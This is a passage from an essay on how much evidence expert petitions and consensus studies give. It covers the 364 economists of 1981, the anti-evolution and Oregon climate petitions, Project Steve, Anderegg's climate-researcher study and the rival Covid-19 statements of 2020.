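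The 364 economists' signatures were clearly not independent. If each economist had been even 10 percent more likely to sign if the statement was true than if it was false, 364 independent signatures would have favoured it by about a million billion to one, and nobody should be that sure of an economic forecast. The names also cluster by university, with 54 from Cambridge and none from Liverpool, Minford's university. Partha Dasgupta, who signed, describes Neild in a tribute published by Trinity College, Cambridge, as one of three people who shaped the intellectual climate of Cambridge economics in the 1970s.

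In Booth's volume, Congdon says that probably more than 90 percent of British university economists believed in the same simple Keynesian model, in which government borrowing adds to spending and taxes subtract from it. He opposed them and gives no source for that figure. But if 364 people get the same answer from one model, their agreement shows what the model predicts and doesn't make the model more reliable.

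Some signatures were stronger evidence than others. Stephen Nickell of the London School of Economics, later a member of the Bank of England's interest rate committee, signed because of his own work on unemployment. Goldman thinks a second expert can add evidence either by reaching the same conclusion by a different route, as Nickell did, or by looking for objections to the first expert's reasons and finding that the objections fail.

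### Followers can still add evidence

The philosopher David Coady (2006) argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman goes too far. He says that a wholly dependent opinion can add something, and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption.

A follower's agreement can sometimes help. Suppose two equally good economists disagree, so their opinions cancel out. A student can't judge the question but has attended both their seminars, and he adopts every opinion of the one who seems more careful. If 70 percent of such students pick the economist who is right, his agreement has a ratio of 70 divided by 30, or about 2.3, even though he would now repeat anything that economist said. Goldman's formula still gives the right answer, since the second ratio is no longer 1. But this means that few real followers may be blind in his sense.

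Jennifer Lackey defends a similar position in her 2013 essay *Disagreement and Belief Dependence: Why Numbers Matter*. People who take someone's word may still be watching for signs that it is unreliable, and be ready to reject it. Their agreement then shows that the claim has passed another check.

Coady also discusses information cascades, which show what is right about Goldman's view. Suppose that economists announce their opinions one at a time, and that each has private evidence with a ratio of 4. If the first two both say yes, the third faces a ratio of 16. Contrary private evidence would only bring it down to 4, so she sensibly says yes whatever her evidence is, and so does everyone after her. If all 364 economists said yes in this way, their opinions would have a combined ratio of only 16, the same as the first two.

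Coady ends with a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. Doing so seems reasonable when the people who agree had a real opportunity to disagree and some ability to tell when they should.

### What signing showed

Economists who received the statement could refuse to sign, but they faced some pressure to agree. Mount (1981), in *The Charge of the 364+1*, imagines an economist seeing the Cambridge postmark, feeling the shadow of Keynes, and longing to belong to the "we" in the covering letter. Mount was making fun of them, but a junior lecturer whose professor passed the statement round probably did find it easier to sign than to explain why not.

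Nobody reported how many economists had seen the statement and declined to sign. Hahn and Neild acknowledged that the response depended on when each university's term ended, how scattered its staff were in the vacation, and the climate of opinion there. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of the share of economists who agreed. Better evidence comes from the statement's opponents. Congdon says the overwhelming majority of British academic economists disapproved of the Budget, and Smith (2006), in *How Maggie beat the experts*, says the 364 represented mainstream academic opinion. Congdon had no wish to exaggerate support for the statement, although a large majority does make its opponents look braver.

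A signature also doesn't show that the person believes every sentence. Hahn and Neild chose terms they hoped would "command wide agreement", and a signature reveals less about the signatory when a statement is easy to sign. The government replied that the 364 hadn't been able to specify any alternative they agreed on. David Laws, a Liberal Democrat politician who studied economics at Cambridge a few years later, suspects it was easier to unite the economists around generalities.

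Nickell writes that he disliked the theory behind points (a) and (d) but approved of (b) and (c), and signed because the statement was "the only show in town". Anyone who cited 364 economists in support of point (a) overcounted by at least one, and probably by many more. Open letters about AI have the same problem.

### What happened next

It has long been possible to check the statement's forecasts against what happened. The table's economic figures and its judgement of manufacturing come from contributors to Booth's volume.

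| Claim | What happened | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) No grounds for expecting permanent control of inflation | Inflation fell from about 22 percent in spring 1980 to 7.6 percent in 1982, and was back at 7.6 percent in 1990 | Disputed |
| (b) A deeper depression | Spending in the economy, after inflation, had been falling at 3.8 percent a year, but grew by 3.3 percent a year over the next five. Unemployment peaked at 12.5 percent in 1983 on one measure and 11.2 percent in 1986 on another | Wrong about spending, right about unemployment |
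| (b) Damage to industry | Manufacturing did worse than in most of the developed world | Largely right |
| (b) A threat to stability | Riots broke out in Brixton in April 1981 and Toxteth in July, but the government won the 1983 election easily | Hard to say |
| (c) There are alternatives | The statement named none | Too vague to test |
| (d) Reject monetarism | The government later quietly dropped the central role of its monetary targets | A recommendation, not a forecast |

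Most people who remember the episode think the 364 were wrong, because the economy began to grow almost as soon as they had spoken. Congdon calls their warning of a deeper depression "hopelessly" wrong. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Can 364 economists all be wrong?* says that growth returned, inflation fell and "eventually employment grew". But unemployment stayed above 11 percent on one measure until 1987. Even Minford, one of Thatcher's two, writing with Matthews, describes the fall in unemployment as "disappointingly slow".

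Nickell argues that the 364 were right. He says a depression deepens whenever the economy grows more slowly than it could. If it could grow by 3 percent a year but grows by 2, output rises but falls further below its potential each year, and unemployment tends to go up. He infers from the rising unemployment that the depression kept deepening until somewhere between 1983 and 1986. He accepts that unemployment had to be high for a time to reduce inflation, but thinks it was already going to be high enough without the Budget.

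Nickell's inference assumes that the lowest unemployment rate Britain could sustain without rising inflation wasn't going up much. If trade unions or the benefit system, for instance, were raising that rate a lot, unemployment could have risen without growth being too slow. Congdon (2006), in *The 364 Economists and the 1981 Budget*, replied that Nickell's argument was wrong. Nickell's definition is sensible for economists, but a newspaper reader in 1981 would probably have taken the warning to mean that output would go on falling. She might also have said that the depression was deepening if her neighbours kept losing their jobs.

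The letter never predicted that inflation would stay high. It said there were no grounds for believing that the policy would control inflation *permanently*. Critics sometimes overstate its error, as when *364 Economists on Economic Policy* says that inflation came down in defiance of the letter's predictions. Wood more fairly objects that monetarists never claimed a temporary fall in demand would control inflation permanently. They thought that would take lasting control of the money supply.

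The recovery also had several possible causes. Interest rates fell by two percentage points on Budget day, though by October they were higher than before the cut, and the pound fell during the year. In a letter to *The Times* in 1983, Hahn compared the 364 to doctors who say there is no reason to think toad's liver cures an infection. If a patient eats some and gets better, that doesn't prove the doctors wrong. This is a good defence of point (a), but not of point (b), because the 364 had also said the economy would get worse. Hahn credited the recovery to lower interest rates. Congdon asked why, in that case, he had organised a protest against a Budget designed to lower them.

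Five contributors to Booth's volume had taken a public side in 1981. Congdon, Minford and Wood had opposed the statement, and Nickell and Maurice Peston had signed it. Twenty-five years later, all five thought they had been right. The publisher, the Institute of Economic Affairs, wasn't neutral either, since Walters was an honorary fellow and Minford a trustee, but it printed both signatories' defences. Laws, who was at school in 1981, thinks the 364 were wrong to predict a deeper recession, but says the definitive history of the battle has yet to be written.

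### Checking a track record

Goldman thinks that laypeople can sometimes check experts' track records because esoteric statements can become exoteric, or checkable by anyone. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Hardly anyone can tell today whether it is true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to check by looking up. A layperson can infer, without learning any astronomy, that a forecaster whose predictions of this kind keep coming true knows something.

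Repairs work the same way. You may not know how to fix an air conditioner, but you can tell when someone has fixed it. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for a success when there were many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the one medicine in thousands that cures you. Goldman adds that experts who have proved themselves can then vouch for others, including people they have trained, so a layperson doesn't have to check everyone.

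The forecast in the 1981 statement is much harder to check than a prediction of an eclipse. Anyone can now look up what happened to unemployment, but judging whether the Budget made it worse requires knowing what would have happened without the Budget. Economists still disagree about that, so this part of the forecast is as esoteric as it was in 1981.

Even a clear result would have been weak evidence of whether the economists could forecast well. Suppose good forecasters are right about yes-or-no questions 80 percent of the time and guessers 50 percent. One correct forecast favours skill by only 1.6 to 1, and one wrong forecast favours guessing by 2.5 to 1. Ten correct forecasts out of ten on unrelated questions would favour skill by about 110 to 1. The 364 economists made a single joint forecast, so if it was wrong, it counts as one mistake rather than 364.

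People also choose which forecasts to remember. Campaign for Independent Britain's *can so many economists get it wrong* responded to a survey in which more than 90 percent of academics thought the possibility of Brexit would cause uncertainty in the markets. The group argued that this majority could be wrong, since 364 economists had been wrong in 1981. Even if the group is right about 1981, that is one selected example, like Fleischmann and cold fusion, and it doesn't show how often such majorities are wrong.

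## Petitions against evolution and climate science, and Project Steve

Nobody reported how many economists declined to sign in 1981, or how many people declined to sign two longer American petitions, one about evolution and the other about climate change. But we can estimate how many people were qualified to sign the two petitions.

### The Dissent from Darwinism

The Discovery Institute's *A Scientific Dissent from Darwinism* began as a magazine advertisement in 2001. The institute, a Seattle think tank, promotes intelligent design, the idea that a designer explains some features of living things better than evolution does. The broadcaster PBS had just shown its series *Evolution*, and the institute complained that PBS spokespeople claimed the support of "virtually every reputable scientist in the world". It offered about 100 scientists as proof that this claim was false.

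The signers endorse two sentences. In the first, they say they are sceptical of claims that random mutation and natural selection can "account for the complexity of life". In the second, they say that people should examine the evidence for Darwinian theory carefully, which hardly anyone could object to.

Even the first sentence is milder than the title. Someone can agree with it and still accept that living things share ancestors, and biologists who fully accept evolution also study other mechanisms, such as genetic drift, in which gene variants become more or less common by chance. When Skip Evans of the National Center for Science Education (NCSE) looked into the original list, several signers said they accepted common ancestry. Bob Davidson, who signed later, has called the scientific evidence for evolution "overwhelming", according to the TalkOrigins Archive's *Claim CA111.1*. Anyone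 who counts every signer as a scientist who rejects evolution is therefore overcounting.

Signers of the Discovery Institute's petition need either a doctorate in a science (including mathematics, engineering and computer science) or a medical degree and a post as professor of medicine. Why Evolution Is True's *The Discovery Institute’s “Scientific Dissent from Darwinism” not so scientific* (2019) quotes the rule. The mathematician David Bailey counted 1,187 names in October 2022, as he reports in Science Meets Religion's *Dissenters from evolution* (2023). Of these, 334 (28 percent) had a doctorate or a job in a field close to evolution, such as biology, genetics or geology.

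The others include chemists, surgeons, many engineers and an associate professor of aviation. The Discovery Institute's *A Scientific Dissent from Darwinism* (2023), an updated copy of the list, also names Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a famous IBM operating system. That experience would make him an excellent source for Ruth on a question about software, but it doesn't make him an authority on evolution.

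The institute lists signers "by doctoral degree or current position", so it can choose whichever looks more impressive. It lists Raymond Bohlin with the University of Texas at Dallas, where he earned his doctorate, although he worked for Probe Ministries, a religious organisation.

Denis Alexander and Ronald Numbers estimated that the roughly 700 people on the list in 2007 made up less than 0.023 percent of the world's scientists, which implies a total of more than three million. Using the same total, 1,187 signers would be about 0.04 percent. Their share of the people eligible to sign is somewhat higher, because not all scientists have doctorates. Among biologists working in the United States, about 105 out of roughly 955,000 had signed by 2007, or 0.01 percent.

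In 2019, the Discovery Institute's *Skepticism About Darwinian Evolution Grows as Over 1000 Scientists* (2019) announced that the list had passed 1,000 names. But a list that keeps its old names will grow even if doubt is becoming rarer. The 2023 copy still opens with the chemist Philip Skell, who died in 2010. Bailey makes the opposite mistake when he takes slow growth as a sign that dissent isn't spreading. (By his own counts, the list gained about 350 names between 2012 and 2022, so it wasn't even growing very slowly.)

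### Fifteen hundred Steves

NCSE, which defends the teaching of evolution in American schools, answered with a parody called Project Steve. NCSE's *Ten years of Project Steve* (2013) dates its launch to 16 February 2003. Signers need a doctorate or the equivalent, and must be named Steve or a variant such as Stephanie, Esteban or Étienne. The name honours the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who died in 2002. Signers affirm that evolution is a well-supported principle of biology, that there is no serious scientific doubt that it occurred or that natural selection is a major mechanism, and that creationism should not be taught in public school science classes.

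NCSE had planned to stop at 100 Steves but collected most of the first 220 in about a month. It reached its 1,500th Steve on 12 February 2025, according to NCSE's *Project Steve* (2025).

About 1 percent of Americans have a qualifying first name, so NCSE treats each Steve as standing for about 100 scientists:

scientists who would sign = Steves who signed ÷ share of scientists called Steve = 1,500 ÷ 0.01 = 150,000.

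The 1 percent figure is an average for the whole population. NCSE's *Project Steve Frequently Asked Questions* gives 1.6 percent for males and 0.4 percent for females, and scientists with doctorates have long been mostly men. If three quarters of them are men, 1.3 percent are called Steve, and the estimate falls to about 115,000. Some Steves also live abroad, where the name may be more or less common. NCSE's *Project Steve* mentions a batch of mostly Austrian and German signers, who apparently joined after an appeal in a German-language article for scientists called Stefan or Stefanie.

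But many Steves never heard of the project or didn't bother to sign, so NCSE says "at least", and the true number of scientists who agree is probably much higher than either estimate.

Restricting a list by first name is clever because a scientist's first name has almost nothing to do with their opinion of evolution, so scientists named Steve are nearly as good as a random sample. But the 1,500 signers are another selected list, because each of them chose to sign and we don't know how many Steves refused. If NCSE had written to every Steve with a science doctorate and published all the answers, it would have had a good survey.

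We can use the name Steve to compare the two petitions. Bailey found 815 Steves in fields close to evolution. Among the 334 dissenters in those fields he found two, when we would expect about three if 1 percent of scientists are called Steve. He concludes that several hundred times as many well-qualified scientists accept evolution as dissent from it. But one more dissenting Steve would have cut his ratio by a third, so it is safer to scale up the 815 to about 81,500 scientists and divide by all 334 dissenters. The ratio is then about 240, or about 190 if 1.3 percent of scientists are called Steve.

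Bailey applied his test fairly, excluding Stephen Hawking and the Nobel laureates Steven Weinberg and Steven Chu because they were physicists. Still, his ratio compares signatures, which depend on how hard each side recruited as well as on what scientists think. The two statements also don't quite contradict each other. A biologist named Steve who thinks natural selection is a major mechanism but can't explain all of life's complexity could honestly sign both.

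Project Steve shows that it is easy to collect a long list of scientists who support a popular view, even when 99 percent of people are barred from signing. A reader impressed by 1,187 dissenters should be more impressed by 1,500 Steves, or by neither list. The project doesn't prove that evolution is true, and NCSE says the signers realise that science isn't decided by voting.

A survey is better evidence of what share of scientists accept evolution. Bailey cites a 2015 Pew Research Center survey in which 98 percent of respondents from a large American scientific society said that humans have evolved over time. That claim is easier to agree with than one about natural selection. In a 2009 Pew survey, 87 percent of scientists said that evolution happens through natural processes such as natural selection.

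### The Oregon Petition

Arthur Robinson, a chemist who also signed the Dissent from Darwinism, launched the Global Warming Petition Project in 1998 from his Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, and relaunched it in 2007. Most people call it the Oregon Petition. Its signers urge the American government to reject the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. They also say there is no convincing evidence that these gases are causing, or will cause in the foreseeable future, "catastrophic heating" of the atmosphere.

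Someone who accepts that humans are warming the planet, but expects the warming to be moderate, could agree with that sentence. Yet in 2008 Robinson's organisation said the number of signatures showed that any consensus among American scientists was against the idea of human-caused warming (WorldNetDaily, 2008).

The petition has 31,487 signatures. Signers need only a bachelor's degree in one of a wide range of fields, including medicine and engineering. Snopes' *30000 scientists reject climate change* gives a breakdown from the petition's own website, in which 9,029 signers have a PhD and 12,715 have only a bachelor's degree. The largest group by field is engineering and general science, with 10,102. The atmospheric, environmental and Earth sciences together account for 3,805, including 39 in climatology, or about one in 800 of all signers.

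Skeptical Science's *The tricks employed by the flawed OISM Petition Project to cast doubt* gives a figure that the organisers left out. About 10.6 million people earned an American degree that met the petition's requirement between the academic year 1970–71 and 2008, and the signers amount to 0.3 percent of that total. The total includes some people who have died and leaves out everyone who graduated earlier, but no plausible correction would make the share large. Scholars and Rogues' *Federal employment data shows OISM climate change denying petition project tiny minority* (2015) instead counts the people working in the relevant fields in 2013, about 7.2 million, and gets a little over 0.4 percent.

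These percentages are minimums, like the one for Dan's five names, because most of the 10.6 million graduates probably never saw the petition. The organisers needed to report how many people they had asked, so that readers could calculate a response rate. Avery (2008), who supported the petition, says Robinson mailed the new petition to earlier signers and asked them to recruit others. Because people tend to know others who share their opinions, even a response rate would have been hard to interpret for these later signatures.

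Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote the covering letter for the first mailing, and the enclosed article closely imitated the format of the academy's journal. The academy said publicly that it had nothing to do with the petition or the article. Robinson said he had copied the format only because scientists like to read it. But some people may have signed because they thought the academy agreed, and their signatures would be weak evidence of their own judgement.

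### Checking the names

Pranksters soon got Charles Darwin, several *Star Wars* characters and the Spice Girl Geri Halliwell, who was listed with a degree in microbiology, onto the petition. Robinson told a reporter that with thousands of signatures coming in, "there's no way of filtering out a fake". The project later accepted signatures only by post and said it had verified 95 percent of the scientists, but didn't say how. Readers can't easily check, because the list gives names without employers. The Dissent from Darwinism is easier to check because it gives a university or a job for nearly everyone.

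The fake names hardly matter, because even if one name in 20 were fake, nearly 30,000 real ones would be left. It matters more whether the real signers know the subject and still agree with the petition.

Musser (2001), in *Climate of Uncertainty*, reports a check by the magazine *Scientific American*. It took a random sample of 30 from the 1,400 signers who claimed a PhD in a climate-related science, and could identify 26 of them:

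- 11 still agreed with the petition. One of these was an active climate researcher, two others had relevant expertise, and eight had signed after an informal evaluation.
- Six said they would not sign it now.
- Three did not remember it.
- One had died, and five never answered.

Of the 20 who replied, only 11 stood by their signatures. The magazine estimated that the petition's supporters included about 200 climate researchers. That estimate rests on three people in the sample, so the true figure could easily be 50 or 400. Still, a random sample of 30 names and some telephone calls revealed more about the signers' expertise than the other 31,000 names did.

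### Dissenters who stay silent

The organisers' best defence is that they were answering an exaggeration. Avery calls the Oregon Petition a counterweight to the mantra that "all scientists agree". The petition does refute that claim, though the one active climate researcher in the sample would have been enough to do so. The Discovery Institute likewise said it wanted to rebut claims that *no* reputable scientist doubts Darwinism, and its first 100 names were more than enough for that. But PBS, as quoted by the institute itself, had said "virtually every", and a hundred exceptions among millions don't contradict that.

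Defenders of the Dissent add that its signers are only a small part of the opposition. Newman (2019) reports that David Klinghoffer of the Discovery Institute argues that each signer stands for many private sceptics. BreakPoint, a Christian commentary programme, says that many stay silent because speaking up would be career suicide. A young biologist without a permanent post would plausibly hesitate to sign. To see how much this could matter, suppose that there are three million scientists and 10.6 million science graduates, and that each signer stands for a fixed number of dissenters, including the signer.

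| Dissenters per signer | Share of scientists who dissent from Darwinism | Share of graduates who agree with the Oregon Petition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 3% |
| 100 | 4% | 30% |
| Needed to reach half | about 1,260 | about 170 |

With 100 dissenters per signer, the Dissent would still represent a small minority, while the Oregon Petition would represent nearly a third of graduates. NCSE also multiplies by 100, but it bases that number on how common the name Steve is. Klinghoffer has no comparable figure, and fear is only one reason people don't sign petitions. Most have never seen the petition or have better things to do. An engineer at a car factory has little to fear from expressing an opinion about the climate. Nearly everyone who accepts evolution has also signed nothing, so silence can't be counted as support for only one side.

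In the Discovery Institute's 2019 announcement, the biologist Douglas Axe says that every scientist should be sceptical of Darwin's mechanism, and that most scientists' failure to admit this shows the effect of peer pressure. But the length of the list is not evidence if a long list is taken to show doubt and a short one to show fear of admitting it.

Asking people in a way that can't hurt them would give better evidence. Pew published percentages rather than names, so its respondents had much less to fear than a signer does. If half of the scientists in the 2015 survey had really doubted that humans evolved, about 24 in every 25 doubters would have had to hide it from the pollsters. On the 2009 question, where up to 13 percent didn't choose natural processes, about three in four doubters would have had to hide it, which is less absurd but still requires many scientists to lie.

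Climate scientists have answered anonymous surveys too. *Scientific Consensus on Global Warming* describes two by Dennis Bray and Hans von Storch, who questioned more than 530 climate scientists from 27 countries in 1996 and again in 2003. Anonymity deals with the fear but doesn't prevent selection bias. Bray and von Storch advertised the 2003 survey in a meteorological journal, so scientists with strong opinions may have been more eager to take part.

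Researchers can also avoid asking anyone for a direct answer. They could give half of a random sample of biologists four harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. The other half would get the same four plus the first sentence of the Dissent. If the first group agreed with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 30 percent of biologists would share the doubt, although no individual would have admitted to it. If only 5 percent expressed the doubt when asked directly, Klinghoffer would have good evidence that some biologists keep quiet about it, and an estimate of how many.

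An easier test is to compare working biologists with retired ones, who have no career left to lose. If fear hides a lot of dissent, retired biologists should express noticeably more. They also trained earlier, so a fair comparison would ask the same people before and after they retire. BreakPoint also complains that scientific journals rarely accept work from people who reject Darwinism. If so, counting published papers would miss some of the same dissenters.

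## Comparing publication records: climate researchers and Covid-19 signatories

Nobody could tell how many signers of the Oregon Petition studied the climate until a magazine contacted some of them. In 2010, Stanford biologist William Anderegg and three colleagues addressed the same problem for more than a thousand people by looking up what each had published. Their paper, *Expert credibility in climate change*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

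In a commentary defending it, Anderegg, Prall and colleagues compare someone who wonders about climate change to a cancer patient. Few patients can read all the research on a treatment, so patients rely on oncologists. They would rather know what 97 percent of oncologists think than what any one oncologist thinks, and they should care much less about the opinion of an outspoken cardiologist.

### Sorting 1,372 researchers

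The team inferred researchers' views from public records instead of surveying them. It counted people as convinced that humans had caused much of the recent warming if they had contributed to the 2007 scientific report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, or had signed one of four public statements calling for action. It counted people as unconvinced if they had signed a public statement from 1992 or later that expressed doubt. There were 903 convinced and 472 unconvinced researchers, with three people in both groups.

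The team then counted each person's climate papers on Google Scholar and excluded everyone with fewer than 20. This removed about 80 percent of the unconvinced researchers but less than 10 percent of the convinced ones.

| Researchers | Share who were unconvinced |
|---|---|
| All 1,372 | 34% |
| The 908 with at least 20 climate papers | 10% |
| The 200 with the most climate papers | 2.5% |
| The 100 with the most | 3% |
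| The 50 with the most | 2% |

The 34 percent in the first row depends on how many signatures the doubters' organisers had collected, so it is not an estimate of what climate researchers think. The steep fall in that share among more prolific researchers is more telling.

The team also compared how much the two groups had published. The 50 most prolific convinced researchers had written 408 papers each on average, against 89 for the 50 most prolific unconvinced ones. Scientific American reported these figures as averages for the whole of each group. Comparing only the top 50 exaggerates the difference, because 50 people are the top 6 percent of the convinced group but more than half of the 93 unconvinced researchers who passed the cut-off. The convinced group's top 50 would therefore have published more even if the two groups were otherwise alike. The citation gap was smaller, with papers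 by convinced researchers receiving about 64 percent more citations, according to Discover's *'Doubters' of Climate Change Lack Scientific Expertise*.

### People who signed nothing

The study covers only people who had taken a public position or worked on the IPCC report. Anderegg and his colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some employers forbid their staff to sign such statements. Five of the 200 most prolific researchers were unconvinced. If only one in five doubters of that standing had ever signed anything, there would be about 25 of them alongside the 195 convinced researchers, or 11 percent of the total. This share is several times the published figure but still a small minority, and counting any convinced researchers who had also kept quiet would lower it.

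Anderegg and colleagues rely on surveys for the views of researchers who have not taken a public position. Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman surveyed 3,146 Earth scientists in 2009, and 97 percent of those who actively published on climate said that human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. That group had only 77 people, so the percentage is less precise than it sounds. A reader who commented on the Anderegg team's defence was more impressed that 47 percent of petroleum geologists agreed, since their income gave them a reason not to. He has a point, because when people hold an opinion that goes against their interests, the evidence is more likely to be the reason.

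The team also had to assume that the IPCC's authors agreed with its report. They argued that anyone who rejected its main conclusions would probably have resigned. Of 619 contributors, 117 had also signed a statement supporting action, and one had signed a statement expressing doubt. About 500 had signed neither, but the results were similar when the team counted only those who had signed a supporting statement as convinced.

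One researcher complained that the team had classed him as unconvinced because of something he signed in 1992. The team replied that moving him would only strengthen their result, since he was the only unconvinced person in the top 50. They were right, but his complaint also shows that an old signature is a poor guide to what someone thinks now, as *Scientific American* found with the Oregon Petition.

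Even climate scientists who accepted the majority view had reservations about this kind of study. The week the paper came out, Gavin and Eric wrote on the climate science blog RealClimate that few scientists answer surveys, so researchers fall back on indirect evidence, which may not fit the consensus they want to test. They added that the consensus is often poorly defined.

### Two camps

In *Climate denier, skeptic, or contrarian?*, O'Neill and Boykoff (2010) objected to the study's use of "climate denier" as a key term. They thought the term moralistic and too close to Holocaust denial, and warned that dividing researchers into two groups would polarise the debate. *Labeling opinions in the climate debate*, a review of such labels, likewise argues that polarised labels help make the debate combative.

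Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010), in *Reply to O'Neill and Boykoff*, answered that they had called their groups only "convinced" and "unconvinced" in their methods and results. They agreed that finer distinctions would be better, but said these would have required judging people's motives, whereas anyone can check a signature.

They also defended the split by pointing out that only three of the 1,372 people were in both groups, two of them because they had signed something by mistake. Hardly anyone signs statements on both sides, then, but that doesn't mean opinion falls into two camps, because people in the middle have little reason to sign anything. A researcher who thinks that humans cause most of the warming but expects it to be mild might have signed a doubting statement, a supporting one or neither. The study therefore shows that few prolific researchers publicly opposed the IPCC's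 conclusions, but not how sure the rest were or how bad they expected warming to be.

### Contrarians in journals and in the news

Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility*, compared publication records with press coverage. They listed 386 "contrarians" from three sources: speakers at conferences held by the Heartland Institute, which opposes mainstream climate policy; lead authors of a report written to rival the IPCC's; and people profiled by DeSmog, a website that tracks climate disinformation. For comparison, they chose the 386 most-cited authors from about 200,000 papers on climate change. They then searched some 100,000 news articles and blog posts for both sets of names.

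Only 224 of the contrarians had published any of those papers, so the team compared these with the 224 most-cited scientists.

| | Contrarians | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Climate papers (224 in each group) | 3,367 | 12,665 |
| Citations of those papers | 130,833 | 992,206 |
| Media articles, all sources (386 in each group) | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| Media articles, 30 mainstream outlets (386 in each group) | 2,482 | 2,463 |
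| Media articles, 30 mainstream outlets (224 in each group) | 1,619 | 2,235 |

The citation gap is nearly worthless as evidence, though it looks much larger than Anderegg's, because the scientists were chosen only for having the most citations, and any group would look undistinguished beside them. The contrarians were mostly people who had given public talks or attracted a campaigning website's attention, and they included politicians and business people. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020), in *Addendum*, concede that it would be tautological to conclude from their groups that scientists have more authority or that contrarians get more coverage. They say their results concern the two differences combined. Even at similar levels of publication, the contrarians appeared in the media more often.

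That comparison is better, but selection still affects it. If two scientists have ten papers each and only one speaks at political conferences, that one will probably be in the news more, whatever their views on the climate. The counts also include articles that mention a contrarian only to dismiss him.

The study does show that newspaper readers get a poor sample of scientific opinion. Anyone who judged that opinion by how often these names appeared in the 30 mainstream outlets would have guessed that scientists were split almost exactly in half. Ruth could easily have found her programmer by reading the news.

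Studies like these can also affect the people in them. Critics of Anderegg's paper called it a blacklist, although it printed no names and only linked to statements that people had chosen to sign. Petersen's team did print some names in their charts, but removed them about two weeks later (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019, *Author Correction*). A scientist who expects to appear on such a list may decide not to sign the next statement, which would make later studies of signatures less reliable.

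### Do majorities cite themselves into authority?

Researchers need other researchers to approve their papers for publication and to cite them. If most of a field believes something false, its members will still review and cite one another's work, and the few who disagree may look like lesser experts because of their opinion. Lawrence Bodenstein made this objection to Anderegg's paper in a letter to the journal, *Regarding Anderegg et al. and climate change credibility* (2010). If he is right, the study's argument is circular, because it uses the majority's approval to show that the majority deserves to be believed.

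Suppose, for example, that a field has 95 researchers in the majority and 5 dissenters, all equally good, and each writes one paper with 20 references. If everybody cited only their own side, each paper would still get 20 citations on average, so there would be no gap. A gap appears if the dissenters give half of their references to the majority, whose work they have to discuss, while the majority gives 1 percent of its references to the dissenters. The dissenters' papers then get about 14 citations each and the majority's get about 20, nearly 50 percent more, although the researchers are equally good.

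After allowing for how much each group had published, Petersen's team found that the 224 contrarians cited the 224 scientists 20 times as often as the scientists cited them. This fits Bodenstein's worry, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the contrarians' papers were less useful, and citation counts can't distinguish the two.

Citations can also express disagreement. *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* gives the invented example of a paper that cites an earlier one only to reject its claim that coffee causes cancer. Some of the dissenters' citations may therefore come from people who think they are wrong, which would make the gap in approval larger than the gap in citations.

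Anderegg and his colleagues replied that nobody had produced data showing that journals were suppressing dissent, and that Google Scholar covers a wide range of publications, including journals friendly to dissenters. This answers the complaint about publishing better than the complaint about citations, because other researchers may still not cite a paper that a friendly journal publishes.

The team also looked for signs of expertise that journals don't control. They could find no doctorate in a natural science for 30 percent of a sample of the unconvinced, compared with an estimated 5 percent of a sample of published climate scientists. Nearly half of the remaining unconvinced researchers specialised in geology. Checking doctorates is useful because people usually earn them before they become known as dissenters. But the comparison is biased, because all the climate scientists sampled had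 published in scientific journals, while the unconvinced sample included people who had only signed a statement.

Citation counts also reflect where researchers work and how long their careers have been. Carbon Brief reported in June 2026 that, of the 500 most-cited climate authors in a new database, almost half were at American institutions, 4 percent came from the global south, and 10 percent were women. *Who Speaks for Science?* adopts the historian Naomi Oreskes's idea that an expert consensus is more credible when the community is diverse enough for its members to check one another's biases. Climate science falls short of this standard in nationality and sex. This lack of diversity seems more likely to affect which countries' floods and droughts get studied than findings on how much warming carbon dioxide causes, a question physicists in many countries have worked on for over a century.

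The dissenters may not have a rival account for the majority to suppress. Light (2022) found that scientists who oppose the climate consensus are outside the network of those who support it, but form no coherent network of their own. Their agreement would be impressive if they had reached one alternative theory independently, but if they reject the majority view for incompatible reasons, at most one of their alternatives can be right.

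### Could the majority simply be wrong?

Jarle Aarstad objected in another letter that the dominant view among climate scientists may not be judged true in the long run. A publication record can't rule this out. In *Reply to Aarstad*, Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010) answered that managing risk is more relevant than waiting for that judgment, and that no data supported claims of groupthink or conspiracy in climate science.

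The point about risk is sound, since people insure their houses without knowing whether they will burn down. But it changes the subject from whether the majority is right to what to do when it probably is. To answer Aarstad directly, we would need to know how often such majorities have been wrong. Decision Science News acknowledges that Galileo and Einstein defied the experts of their day, but says that if many people know more than you do and think you are wrong, you probably are.

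Galileo and Einstein are selected examples. Slate Star Codex's *How Common Are Science Failures?* suggests a fairer way to count failures, which is to define them in advance. Among other conditions, the mistake should date from after 1900, concern a fundamental theory of a whole field, and involve stubborn resistance to the truth rather than slowness to discover it. These conditions are debatable, but they exclude both Aristotle's physics and a small group of biologists who miscounted a shrew's chromosomes.

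### Two statements about Covid-19

In October 2020, about two months before Britain began vaccinating the public against Covid-19, two groups of scientists published opposite advice. The Great Barrington Declaration called for "focused protection", in which governments would shield the old and the sick while everyone else went back to something like normal life. The John Snow Memorandum, published in *The Lancet*, called for controlling the spread of the virus among everybody until vaccines and treatments arrived.

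The two sides also disagreed about herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that an infection stops spreading widely. The Declaration said every population would eventually reach it. The Memorandum said that pursuing it by letting people catch the virus was unethical, and that sealing off the vulnerable was probably impossible.

Times Higher Education's *Are open letters an appropriate channel for scientific debate?* reported that more than 6,900 scientists, researchers and health workers had signed the Memorandum, while more than 12,000 scientists and 36,000 medical practitioners had signed the Declaration. However, the Declaration's website named only 443 of its scientists, so outsiders could not check the rest.

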